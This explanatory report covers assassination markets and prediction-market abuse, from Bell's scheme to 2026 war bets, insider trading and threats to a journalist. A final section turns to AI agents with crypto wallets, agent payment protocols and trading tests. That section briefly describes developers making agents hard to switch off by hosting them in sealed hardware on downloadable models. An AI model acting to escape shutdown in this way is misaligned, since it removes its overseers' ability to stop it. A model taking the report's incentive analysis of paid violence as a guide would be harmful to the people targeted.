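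Sukumaran, in *Cryptology, Digital Assassination and the Terrorism Futures Markets* (2004), saw some resemblance between the Pentagon's plan and Bell's. Both would have paid people for correct forecasts, possibly including forecasts of a killing. But Bell's donors would have been paying for a death they wanted, whereas the Pentagon wanted to know about attacks so it could stop them. Under the Pentagon's plan, a killer would also have had to collect the winnings from a US government contractor.

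### The 2013 "Assassination Market" site

By 2013 bitcoin had made something like Bell's scheme possible. That year someone using the name Kuwabatake Sanjuro opened a website called Assassination Market on Tor, a network that hides where its users and websites are. Sanjuro told *Forbes* that the aim was to destroy "all governments, everywhere". Visitors could add bitcoin to a prize for a public figure's assassination. Euronews' *Bitcoin assassination market targets include Bernanke and Obama* (2013) explained that whoever correctly predicted the date would receive the money, because the site treated a correct date as proof of responsibility.

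The site had six targets when *Forbes* reported on it in November 2013, according to CoinDesk's *Sinister New Site 'Assassination Market' Enables Users to Contribute Bitcoins for Murder* (2013). They included President Barack Obama, National Security Agency director Keith Alexander, and Swedish justice minister Beatrice Ask. The largest prize, on Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, was 124.14 bitcoin, which The Independent valued at roughly $75,000. Digital Trends reported that Obama's prize was 40.26 bitcoin, which was worth about $24,000 at the same exchange rate.

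The prizes then grew without new contributions because bitcoin's price rose, and by July 2018 the one on Bernanke was worth just over $1 million. Harper's Magazine reported that Sanjuro cashed out the funds that year. The site had long been idle by then, and nobody had killed any of the targets.

This is only weak evidence that a large prize isn't enough. A million dollars is more than almost any bettor could win in a thin market, but the site probably never made a real offer of that much. It looked defunct by 2015, when the prize was worth far less, and Bernanke had left the Federal Reserve in early 2014. Even at the start, a would-be killer had only an anonymous stranger's promise of payment, and Digital Trends warned then that many such sites could easily be scams. The donors' money went to Sanjuro, whether or not Sanjuro had planned that from the beginning.

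### Death contracts on Augur

Augur, the permissionless market, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2018. Its smart contracts held the stakes, so users didn't have to trust someone like Sanjuro with their money. Within about two weeks, users had created contracts on the deaths of public figures. Vice found contracts on the actress Betty White, Donald Trump, and the businessmen Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett, and The Independent quoted a Reddit thread that also named Senator John McCain. Other contracts would pay if a mass shooting or terrorist attack killed or injured at least a certain number of people.

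One contract required that the person be "killed, not die of natural causes or accidents", according to CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived*. This wording made the contract a better bounty than Bell's prize, because speculators couldn't win by betting on somebody old or ill. It also made the contract harder to settle, since someone would have to decide how the person had died.

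The death markets attracted very little money. An early count in *Betting On Death* found bets on only two deaths, with $147.19 on Betty White's and $4.22 on that of Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Trump's contracts later attracted about $23,500, which was around 1.5% of the money on Augur at the time and far less than the $684,506 on the year-end price of Ethereum's currency. Reason reported that one person had created the first Trump contract for fun after a discussion on Twitter. Trading was thin across Augur. BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* (2018) found that only about a tenth of the roughly 1,200 contracts in October 2018 had anyone on the other side of the bet. Users had to install an app and connect it to the Ethereum network before they could bet.

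The Forecast Foundation, the non-profit behind Augur, said that it had no power to censor or change contracts. This had become true only recently, on 23 July, when the developers gave up an "escape hatch" that had let them shut the system down. The first death contracts had already appeared by then. Gerard (2018), in *Augur's big problem is not the assassination markets*, suggested that the developers wanted deniability. Micah Zoltu, a developer who had worked on Augur, told CoinDesk that they did it so that a government that got control of the foundation could not turn the system off.

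Augur's co-founder Joey Krug told BreakerMag that there were still two ways to stop a payout. The people who ran Ethereum's computers could refuse to process the transactions. More realistically, Augur's reporters could declare a contract invalid, and its traders would get their money back. Reporters held Augur's own token and staked it on their answers. Those who disagreed with the eventual consensus lost their stake, so each had a reason to give the answer they expected from everyone else. If the token holders could not agree, Augur could split into two versions, and CoinDesk imagined an "Augur Dark" that paid out on assassinations. Websites that listed Augur's contracts could also leave some out, as Predictions.Global did with the death contracts, but this only made them harder to find.

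It isn't clear how the reporters settled the death contracts. White, Trump, Bezos and Buffett all survived 2018, so any contract that ended that year would have paid the "no" side or returned the stakes. McCain died of brain cancer in August. A contract on his death from any cause would have paid people who bet on it because they had read about his illness, unless the reporters declared it invalid. There is no sign that the contracts led anyone to attempt a killing, which was unlikely with so little money at stake.

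Bell was delighted all the same. "I've been waiting twenty-three years," he told Harper's Magazine. But the new markets offered less anonymity than he had imagined. Someone close to Augur told CoinDesk that the creator of one death contract had funded their wallet through the crypto exchange Binance and was almost certainly traceable.

### Murder-for-hire sites that took the money

While Augur's death contracts attracted little money, other websites collected much more from people who wanted someone killed. Customers ordered a murder and paid for it directly, so these sites weren't assassination markets. But they show how many people will pay for a killing, and what happens when nobody can check that the seller is honest.

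The best-known murder-for-hire scam was Besa Mafia, which appeared by early 2016. Its operator, who went by Yura, renamed it several times after hackers exposed it. A customer would choose a type of violence from a menu, upload the target's photograph and address, and send bitcoin that the site promised to hold until the job was done. Yura took the money immediately and sent nobody. When the customer complained, Yura blamed some mishap and asked for more money to hire a better killer, or threatened to report the customer to the police. The Hustle's *Inside the dark web's online murder-for-hire scams* cites an estimate that Besa Mafia took over $6.4 million in cryptocurrency, but the basis for that figure is unclear.

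Chris Monteiro, an IT specialist in London, broke into the sites and copied the orders as they came in. Many came from people who knew the target well. In July 2018, for instance, a customer paid more than $5,000 to have Alexis Stern, an 18-year-old in Minnesota, murdered. The police warned her, and she spent months afraid to go out alone. Other customers named spouses and relatives, and one paid $6,232 to have a betting company employee killed who had told him by phone that he wouldn't get a refund.

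The sites supplied no killers, but at least one customer committed the murder himself. In 2016 Stephen Allwine, a church elder in Minnesota, paid Besa Mafia more than $6,000 to have his wife Amy murdered. He had taken out a $700,000 life insurance policy on her. After another hacker published the site's messages, FBI agents told the couple that somebody had ordered Amy's death, not realising it was her husband. Six months later he shot her and tried to make it look like suicide. Investigators found data on his computer that matched the bitcoin payment, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to life in prison. Vice's *The alleged scammers behind the most notorious murder-for-hire site have been arrested* reports that several people on Monteiro's list were killed by whoever had placed the order.

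The customers were less anonymous than they thought, because Bitcoin's public ledger recorded their payments and the site stored their messages. Tech for Humanity Lab's *Debunking Online Hitmen* describes how investigators traced an Italian customer in 2021 by analysing his cryptocurrency payments. *Kill List*, a summary of a talk by the journalist Miller, says his team's work with the data led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions. More have followed. The courts generally treated payment as proof that a customer was serious, even when the amount was tiny. A Californian who paid less than $5 towards having his stepmother murdered got three years in prison, while a British doctor who ordered a killing but never paid was acquitted.

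Besa Mafia also attracted people willing to commit the violence. One man, who said he had US Navy training, applied because he was broke and offered to kill for $7,500. Yura paid him to burn a car to intimidate Monteiro. Dozens of others made similar enquiries. Yura made his living by taking customers' money without connecting them to the people who offered to kill.

A real killing was arranged through a different kind of site. In March 2019 Russian police arrested two men, aged 17 and 19, for the murder of Yevgeniya Shishkina, a police investigator in Moscow who had been pursuing drug traffickers. BBC journalists found that the customer had hired them through an ordinary dark-web marketplace, where people mostly bought and sold illegal goods, and had paid them in bitcoin. The killers never met the customer. InsideHook's *The Terrifying World of Dark Web Assassins* reports that documents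 pointed to someone Shishkina was investigating. Police identified the killers from surveillance footage of their faces.

Harper's Magazine attributes the difference to trust. Buyers on such marketplaces had received the drugs and weapons they paid for, so they had some reason to trust the next seller. A site that sold only murders had no satisfied customers to point to. Holt and Roddy found that advertisements for hitmen try to make up for this by claiming ties to the military or the mafia. The magazine also asks whether other online contract killings have gone unnoticed, since the police solved this one by using the cameras rather than by tracing the money.

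### What was missing each time?

An assassination market can get someone killed only if a potential killer is willing to commit the murder for the expected payout. That requires anonymity, a deep enough market or large enough prize, and a trustworthy way to settle the bet and pay the winner.

| Case | Anonymity | Depth | Trustworthy resolution | Willing killers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's scheme, 1995 | Missing: no usable digital cash | Untested | Missing: the organisation could keep the money | Untested |
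| Policy Analysis Market, 2001–2003 | Doubtful: a government contractor would have run it | Untested | Probably present | Untested |
| Assassination Market, 2013 | Largely present | About $75,000 on the top target at first | Missing: an anonymous operator held the money | None known |
| Augur, 2018 | Partial: one creator was traceable | Missing: about $23,500 at most | Doubtful: reporters could refund the bets | None known |
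| Murder-for-hire scams, from 2016 | Weak: police traced customers | Thousands of dollars per order | Missing: the operator kept the money | Some applied |
| Moscow killing | Customer hidden from the killers | A direct fee, not a market | Present: the killers received bitcoin | Present |

The 2013 site and the scams both failed as ways to pay for murder because whoever received the money could keep it. Smart contracts, which Augur was already using in 2018, largely solve this problem, but they don't solve the problem of deciding the outcome. A killer who bet on Augur would have needed its reporters to vote to pay for a murder, and they had a strong reason to avoid trouble with the police.

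Augur also lacked depth, but nothing in its design prevented that depth from growing. The supply of killers is harder to judge. The scam sites received applications, but applying through a website is much easier than shooting someone, and the Moscow case shows only that two young men would kill for a fee they trusted they would receive. No past assassination market combined a large payout with a credible promise to pay it, so the absence of killings is weak evidence about what would happen in one that did.

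## What have large markets on war and death shown since 2025?

Markets on war are now large enough to tempt many people, unlike the earlier death markets. Augur's contracts on Donald Trump's death drew about $23,500 in 2018. Between mid-January and early March 2026, traders bet more than $115 million on one Polymarket contract about whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would leave power. That total probably counts a share each time it changes hands, but even a hundredth of it would be about fifty times the total for the Trump contracts.

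### Kalshi's contract on Khamenei

Kalshi's contract on whether Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" by certain dates drew about $54 million. US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. CP24 (2026) reported that the strikes left hundreds dead, including top Iranian officials, and followed a months-long US military build-up. Holders of "yes" shares assumed they had won $1 a share.

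Kalshi froze the market and cited a settlement carve-out in the contract, a term under which a given cause, such as a killing, does not trigger the normal payout. According to DL News, Kalshi settled at the last traded price instead of $1. If the last trade was at $0.40, a customer who had bought 1,000 "yes" shares at $0.20 would receive $400 instead of the $1,000 from an ordinary settlement. Someone who bought at $0.40 just before the strike would only get their money back, so under this rule the killing adds nothing to the value of a share.

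Kalshi explained that it does not allow transactions "directly tied to death", according to a Washington Post report relayed in OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death*. One business executive, whose app showed a $63,000 win he couldn't withdraw, complained that "they changed the rules". Kalshi offered to reimburse bets, fees and losses on trades made before it clarified the terms. The company told Reuters that it had covered customers' net losses "to the tune of millions of dollars", according to Slashdot's *Prediction Market 'Kalshi' Sued for Not Paying $54 Million*.

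Customers sued anyway, in a class action filed on 5 March. They said that Kalshi had invoked the carve-out only after Khamenei was dead, and that the contract covered departure for any cause, including death, in language that was "clear, unambiguous and binary". Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* quotes their argument that, with a US fleet off Iran, death was "in many cases the only realistic" way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. News reports give $54 million both as the amount that customers bet and as the amount that Kalshi owed the winners, but the winners' claims could be well below the total traded.

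The customers seem right about what they were trading. A contract on whether an 85-year-old ruler leaves office during a military build-up is largely a bet on his death, regardless of its terms. The complaints also suggest that many customers didn't know about the carve-out, so it couldn't have discouraged them.

Polymarket had a market on whether Khamenei would be "out" by 28 February. Traders argued about when he had died, apparently because death fully counted as being "out". On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, Polymarket had still paid neither side, and traders were contesting the timeline of the attack to protect their profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). DL News nevertheless thought Polymarket's market closed with much less controversy than Kalshi's.

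### Bets placed with inside knowledge

Traders also bet on when the United States would strike Iran. One congressman put the total at over half a billion dollars, and the bets prompted bills in Congress. Six Polymarket accounts reportedly made about $1 million. DL News reported that new crypto addresses made $1.2 million on bets after Khamenei's death.

These profits are suspicious, but they don't show that the winners had inside knowledge. The build-up was public, and when thousands of people bet on different dates, some will pick the right one. A new address is also weak evidence by itself, because both an official hiding a bet and an ordinary person using a prediction market for the first time as war approached would create one.

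Prosecutors have produced stronger evidence in other cases. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Israel charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet before the June 2025 war with Iran. The best-documented case is that of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, who is the defendant in the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market.

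The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that Van Dyke helped to plan a secret operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, from about 8 December 2025. It also alleges that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and placed about 13 bets, all on "yes". These included bets that Maduro would be out of power, and that US forces would be in Venezuela, by 31 January. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made a profit of about $409,881.

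The Justice Department says he staked $33,034 in total and placed his last bet on 26 January, more than three weeks after the raid. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), citing the indictment, puts the total at $33,934 and the last bet on 2 January, a date that fits the rest of the story better. With either total, he paid between seven and eight cents for each dollar he collected.

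Van Dyke allegedly withdrew most of the money from Polymarket on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. By then, journalists and social media users had noticed the unusual trading. On 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email. He also changed the email address on his crypto exchange account to one not in his name.

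Van Dyke faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one count of wire fraud and one count of making an unlawful monetary transaction. Together, the charges carry up to 60 years in prison. The CFTC also filed a civil case, its first for insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

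Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the bets were "gambling, not hedging", and so were not swaps, the kind of derivative on which the commodities charges depend. They said a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome, and that Maduro's removal was not. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reported that Judge Margaret Garnett responded by asking about Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of classified information, and that the swap was "just part of it". The lawyers said that the wire fraud charge had no victim, and asked who could receive restitution. The traders who sold Van Dyke their shares seem the obvious answer, although many of them would be hard to find.

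*Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case but left for trial the question of whether the contracts are swaps. Days before the trial began, the defence argued that prosecutors could not link the alleged crimes to New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). Jury selection started on 7 December 2026. Van Dyke plans to argue that such trading by military personnel was not widely regarded as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to limit this argument unless he can show that he knew of others' bets when he placed his own.

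Van Dyke helped plan the raid and took part in it. The charges concern what he knew and do not allege that he tried to steer the operation, but his bets gave him a reason to want it to go ahead by the end of January. If all his winning shares had depended on that date, a planner holding them would have gained about $22,000 on average by raising the chance of the raid by five percentage points. A soldier judging whether the weather or the intelligence is good enough to proceed should not have that money at stake.

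### Threats over a missile report

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian ballistic missile hit a forested area outside Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem, about 500 metres from homes. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that it had struck open ground and injured nobody. He did not know that traders on Polymarket had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile did not count as a strike, even if it fell on Israel and caused damage. Fabian's report supported "yes", so traders who held "no" shares wanted him to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

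They first sent polite emails asking for a correction. When Fabian didn't make one, somebody forged a reply in which he appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted, and the forgery spread on X. A journalist at another outlet then passed on an acquaintance's request to change the report. When the journalist confronted him, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on Polymarket, and he offered the journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change.

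Shortly after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim started sending Fabian threats on WhatsApp. He said that if the report cost his group $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He gave details about Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and set a series of deadlines. One message that day read, "86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life." He also offered money.

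Fabian reported the threats to the police, who opened an investigation. He told The Washington Post, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that he had been frightened enough to at least consider revising the report. He left it unchanged and published an account of the threats, hoping to deter others from threatening journalists. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

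Only Haim's messages support the figure of $900,000, and he may have been exaggerating. But a stake of that size could make a threat tempting. If threatening Fabian had a one in ten chance of changing the settlement, it would be worth $90,000 on average to someone with $900,000 at stake. Sending a threat costs almost no money, and someone using a false name on WhatsApp may think the risk of arrest is small. The bettors needed only to change a sentence in a news report, without firing or stopping a missile, and they tried to do it through forgery, bribery and threats.

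### A weather sensor and a song

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris rose sharply and then quickly fell. Polymarket had contracts on the daily temperature in Paris, and DL News reported that a handful of new accounts won large bets on those two days. Betting volume on each day was more than double the usual for that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

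Météo-France, the national weather agency, examined the data and inspected the station, then filed a police complaint about tampering with an automated data processing system. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. The physical findings and the timing of the bets make a scam the most likely explanation, but the complaint alone doesn't show who interfered with the sensor. Whoever did it only needed to alter one instrument's reading to affect the bets.

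In June, Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" suddenly rose to the top of Spotify's US daily chart, apparently because somebody had bought fake streams, while Kalshi was running a $3 million market on the month's most-streamed song. Traders had put Todd's chances below 3%, so a winning bet paid about 30 times the stake, according to Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams*. Nothing suggests that Todd or his label was involved. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reported that Spotify removed about 500,000 streams and asked both companies to take its logo off their sites.

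Caleb Davies, a trader who has made an estimated $1.2 million on prediction markets, had complained to Spotify. He calculated that the song had a 1 in 77 octillion chance of reaching the top spot at random. That figure depends heavily on assumptions about how much listening normally varies, and it doesn't show who was responsible or why they did it. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* stressed that it was still only an accusation that Kalshi traders had bought the streams. Kalshi said it was investigating.

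A trader writing for InGame described a similar suspicion about two other songs. Streams usually fall from Saturday to Sunday, and they fell for 195 of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts. Four songs rose. Two were smaller new releases, for which a rise is not unusual, and the other two were the songs the trader already suspected. All of the extra streams for the suspected songs came from the United States. The trader reported the pattern to Spotify and Kalshi.

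The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) noted that documented cases of outright fraud were still rare, but described music markets as especially vulnerable because fake streams are cheap and easy to buy. Manipulating the five-minute bitcoin contracts was similarly cheap.

### Has anyone committed violence to win a bet?

Nobody in these cases is known to have committed violence to win a bet. The closest case is the attempt to coerce Fabian, which involved death threats but no reported attack. People did profit from violence, but the US and Israeli governments ordered the operations for their own reasons.

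| Route | Case | Money | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreknowledge | Raid on Maduro | Profit of about $410,000 | Criminal trial; jury selection began in December 2026 |
| Foreknowledge | Israel's war with Iran, June 2025 | Unclear | Two people indicted |
| Foreknowledge | US strikes on Iran, 2026 | About $1 million for six accounts | Suspicious profits |
| Coercion | Threats to Fabian | $900,000, according to the sender | Messages published; police investigation |
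| Causing a harmless event | Paris temperature readings | More than double the usual betting | Complaint by Météo-France |
| Causing a harmless event | Streams of "Earrings" | $3 million market | Streams removed; buyer unknown |
| Causing a violent event | None of these cases | None | None |

This pattern is unsurprising because betting on secret information, sending a threat and buying fake streams are all much easier than killing someone.

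The lack of violence is only mildly reassuring, though, because an ordinary bettor has almost no way to cause the events these markets covered, such as the United States bombing Iran or capturing a president. Even a very large stake gives that person little reason to try. The officials, commanders and soldiers who can influence such events would be acting inside a government that already uses force. If one of them brought an attack forward by a day to win a bet, it would look like an ordinary military decision. A deep market on the death of a judge or a local politician would be a much harder test of whether such markets lead to violence.

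Two of the obstacles that held back earlier death markets have shrunk. A soldier with $34,000 made about $410,000, and he didn't have to trust an anonymous website operator to pay him. Bettors still can't rely on anonymity, since investigators identified Van Dyke despite his alleged efforts to hide. But a more careful bettor might have escaped notice, because Van Dyke's trade was large enough to attract attention within days and he had left a trail of email addresses and accounts with companies.

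### Do war markets inform civilians and governments?

Supporters of war markets argue that the prices are useful enough to justify some risk. A family could use the price of a contract on air strikes to help decide whether to leave a city, and a government could use it to check its own analysts' forecasts. The Pentagon and Robin Hanson defended the Policy Analysis Market on similar grounds in 2003. The argument deserves consideration because officials often mislead the public before a war, and traders who believe misleading claims lose money.

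To test how well market prices forecast war, one would collect many war contracts and check whether those priced near $0.10 paid out about one time in ten. The prices would also have to be more accurate than the forecasts already available from analysts and the news. This is difficult to test because many war contracts depend on the same few decisions, as contracts on a US strike by January, February and March do. A hundred contracts may therefore amount to only a handful of independent forecasts. A single surprise proves little either way, since an event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

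The Maduro raid shows that a market's price may reflect little of what an insider knows, which weakens Hanson's argument that an insider's purchase warns others. If the allegations are true, Van Dyke knew the plan and spent a week buying shares, yet the price stayed low enough for him to make about $12 in profit on each dollar he bet.

The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* also reported that prosecutors said the markets gave these events low probabilities at the time. Anyone in Caracas who relied on those prices would have felt fairly safe.

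Suppose instead that his trades had pushed the price to $0.60. Families near the presidential residence could have taken shelter, but Maduro's guards could also have prepared, which would have put the soldiers on the raid in more danger. A government that plans a surprise attack will therefore try to stop its insiders from trading, as the American and Israeli prosecutions show. If it succeeds, the price will mostly reflect public evidence, such as the movement of ships. A market may combine that evidence better than a newspaper does, but that is less useful than advance warning of a secret attack.

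A carve-out makes the price harder to use. Let *r* be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline, and *d* the chance that he dies in office first. If a death settles the contract at the last traded price, and that price is close to today's price *p*, then a share is worth *r* + *dp* on average. Setting this equal to *p* gives

*p* = *r* / (1 − *d*).

With *r* = 4% and *d* = 20%, a share should cost $0.05, even though the chance that he leaves office for any reason is 24%. An Iranian who saw the $0.05 price would learn almost nothing about the danger of an attack. Traders who believed that a death would pay $1 would have valued the same share at $0.24, so the price on Kalshi probably mixed estimates of two different probabilities.

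War markets can also damage the reporting they depend on. After the threats against Fabian, Polymarket's spokesperson acknowledged that attempts to pressure journalists undermine both independent reporting and the markets. Fabian refused to change his report, but he worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings to change theirs. A false report would mislead everyone who read it, including people who had never heard of the bet. None of these cases shows a civilian escaping harm because of a market price, but bettors did spread a forged correction about a missile strike during a war.

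## What can AI agents with wallets do today, and how have they behaved?

As far as anyone knows, people placed the suspicious bets on Maduro, the strikes against Iran and the temperature in Paris, but an AI agent could have placed them. With the right wallet, an agent can already pay strangers, trade crypto tokens and set up smart contracts without asking anyone first. Few agents seem to do much of this yet, and those that researchers have watched trading have mostly lost money.

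### Wallets and shopping agents

Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, began with AgentKit, a developer toolkit it released in 2024. According to Coinbase's documentation, an agent built with AgentKit can create wallets, send and swap tokens, and deploy smart contracts, and developers can add their own actions. These could include betting on a blockchain prediction market. Marino and Juels point out that an agent that can write code might not need a toolkit.

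Agentic Wallets followed in February 2026 and need almost no programming. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, say that an agent can start using one in under two minutes. According to *CDP Agentic Wallet*, a guide for Coinbase's own blockchain, Base, the agent can then sign in, add funds, send stablecoins, swap tokens, find and pay for online services, and charge other agents for its own service. The guide does not list betting or creating smart contracts. The owner sets a spending limit, and the agent can spend below it without approval. In Reppel and Nickerson's example, an agent finds a better return at 3 a.m. and moves the money immediately.

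Coinbase calls these wallets non-custodial, but it keeps more control than the word suggests, because the keys stay in sealed hardware inside its infrastructure and it blocks payments that its screening rates as high-risk. Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin agents use most, describes a similar product in *Agent Wallets*. Signing a payment takes two pieces of a key, the agent sees neither, and Circle cannot move the money by itself.

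Since June 2026, Coinbase has also offered agent accounts to its ordinary customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026), a customer links an existing account and sets a spending limit, and an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can then trade and pay on the customer's behalf. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* (2026) adds that the agent works from a separate sub-account and takes instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to rebalance a portfolio.

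Other consumer agents spend ordinary money. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to its chief executive. If an agent like this placed a bet through its owner's account on a registered exchange, the exchange would know who the owner was, whereas a blockchain wallet can be used without identifying its owner.

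### Payments between programs

To buy something, an agent also needs a seller that can accept payment from software. Coinbase designed x402 for this purpose and named it after "402 Payment Required", a code in the web's basic protocol that had rarely been used.

Suppose an agent is trading on the minister's departure and wants to read a paid news article. It requests the page, and the website's server replies with the code and a price of, say, five cents. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and requests the page again. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, and the server sends the article. No person clicks "pay" at any point. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that it had taken over the standard, with 40 member organisations including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services.

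Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts more weight on proving that the user agreed. Its specification defines two linked records, one of what the agent is buying and one of the payment, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. A new version added support for purchases with no human present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale, following instructions the user gave beforehand. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates this version to 28 April and calls it a very different model of trust from the one today's payment networks are based on.

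Of the systems agents can pay through, x402 is the easiest to measure because its payments appear on public blockchains. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain monitoring firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents each. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million.

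It was hard to tell which of the remaining payers were agents, because a simple script that runs every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decides what to buy. Hodge used two tests. The looser one counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the money. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to have bought from several sellers or to have joined a public registry of agents. Payers who met it accounted for only 0.6% of the money, or about $154,000. Both tests miss agents that keep buying the same thing at the same price, so the true share could be higher. However, the company behind the analysis sells monitoring tools, so it has little reason to understate agent traffic.

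Language models seem to choose crypto readily when asked hypothetical questions about money. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute put 9,000 open-ended money decisions to 36 models without suggesting a currency. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. The institute exists to promote Bitcoin, and the models were answering hypothetical questions rather than making purchases.

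### Finding partners, staying online and hiring people

Two agents that have never dealt with each other need a way to find each other and to judge whether the other will do what it promised. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public lists on a blockchain: one of agents' identities, one of ratings from their customers, and one of independent checks on their work. Anyone can add an agent to the identity list without approval.

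More than 170,000 agents joined between late January and mid-May 2026, but most entries were placeholders. Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and a working address where others could reach the agent, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. The list of independent checks had not opened.

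Between 59% and 91% of the agents' reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like groups of fake accounts under common control. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation cost a median of under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two blockchains. After Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid review left. The murder-for-hire sites failed partly because nobody could tell an honest seller from a fraud, and these ratings would not have helped buyers do so.

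Some developers also try to make agents hard to switch off. ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents, partners with Oasis, the network that hosts agents in sealed hardware. Marino and Juels report that agents hosted there can send crypto and deploy smart contracts on Ethereum, and that at least one company is using Oasis to build financial agents. Such an agent may still rely, as many do, on a language model run by a company that can cut it off. A developer can remove that dependence by using a model whose files anyone may download.

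Agents can pay people as well as programs. Luna, a virtual pop star with her own wallet, ran a contest on X in which people painted murals of her. The agent picked the winners and paid them in crypto. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through a software interface. A *Wired* reporter who signed up that month found that much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. Even so, an agent with money can use the site to arrange a task in the physical world without its operator speaking to the person who does it.

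### How well do agents trade?

Stories of agents that make large profits quickly are common, but people whose bots lose money have little reason to post about it. Olas, a crypto project, offers agents that bet on prediction markets for their owners. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, can bet on Polymarket while the owner sleeps, and some users say it earns them as much as $12,000 a week. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* repeats the claim but also quotes the head of an AI evaluation company, who says that only about 30% of Polymarket wallets make a profit and that many automated strategies fail without anyone hearing about it.

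*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a fairer test. It gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders. The researchers capped any one position at 15% of the account, and no human could overrule a trade. On Kalshi, the models all chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects from the weather to award shows. From 9 February they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search all the contracts.

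| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades | Return on Polymarket | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

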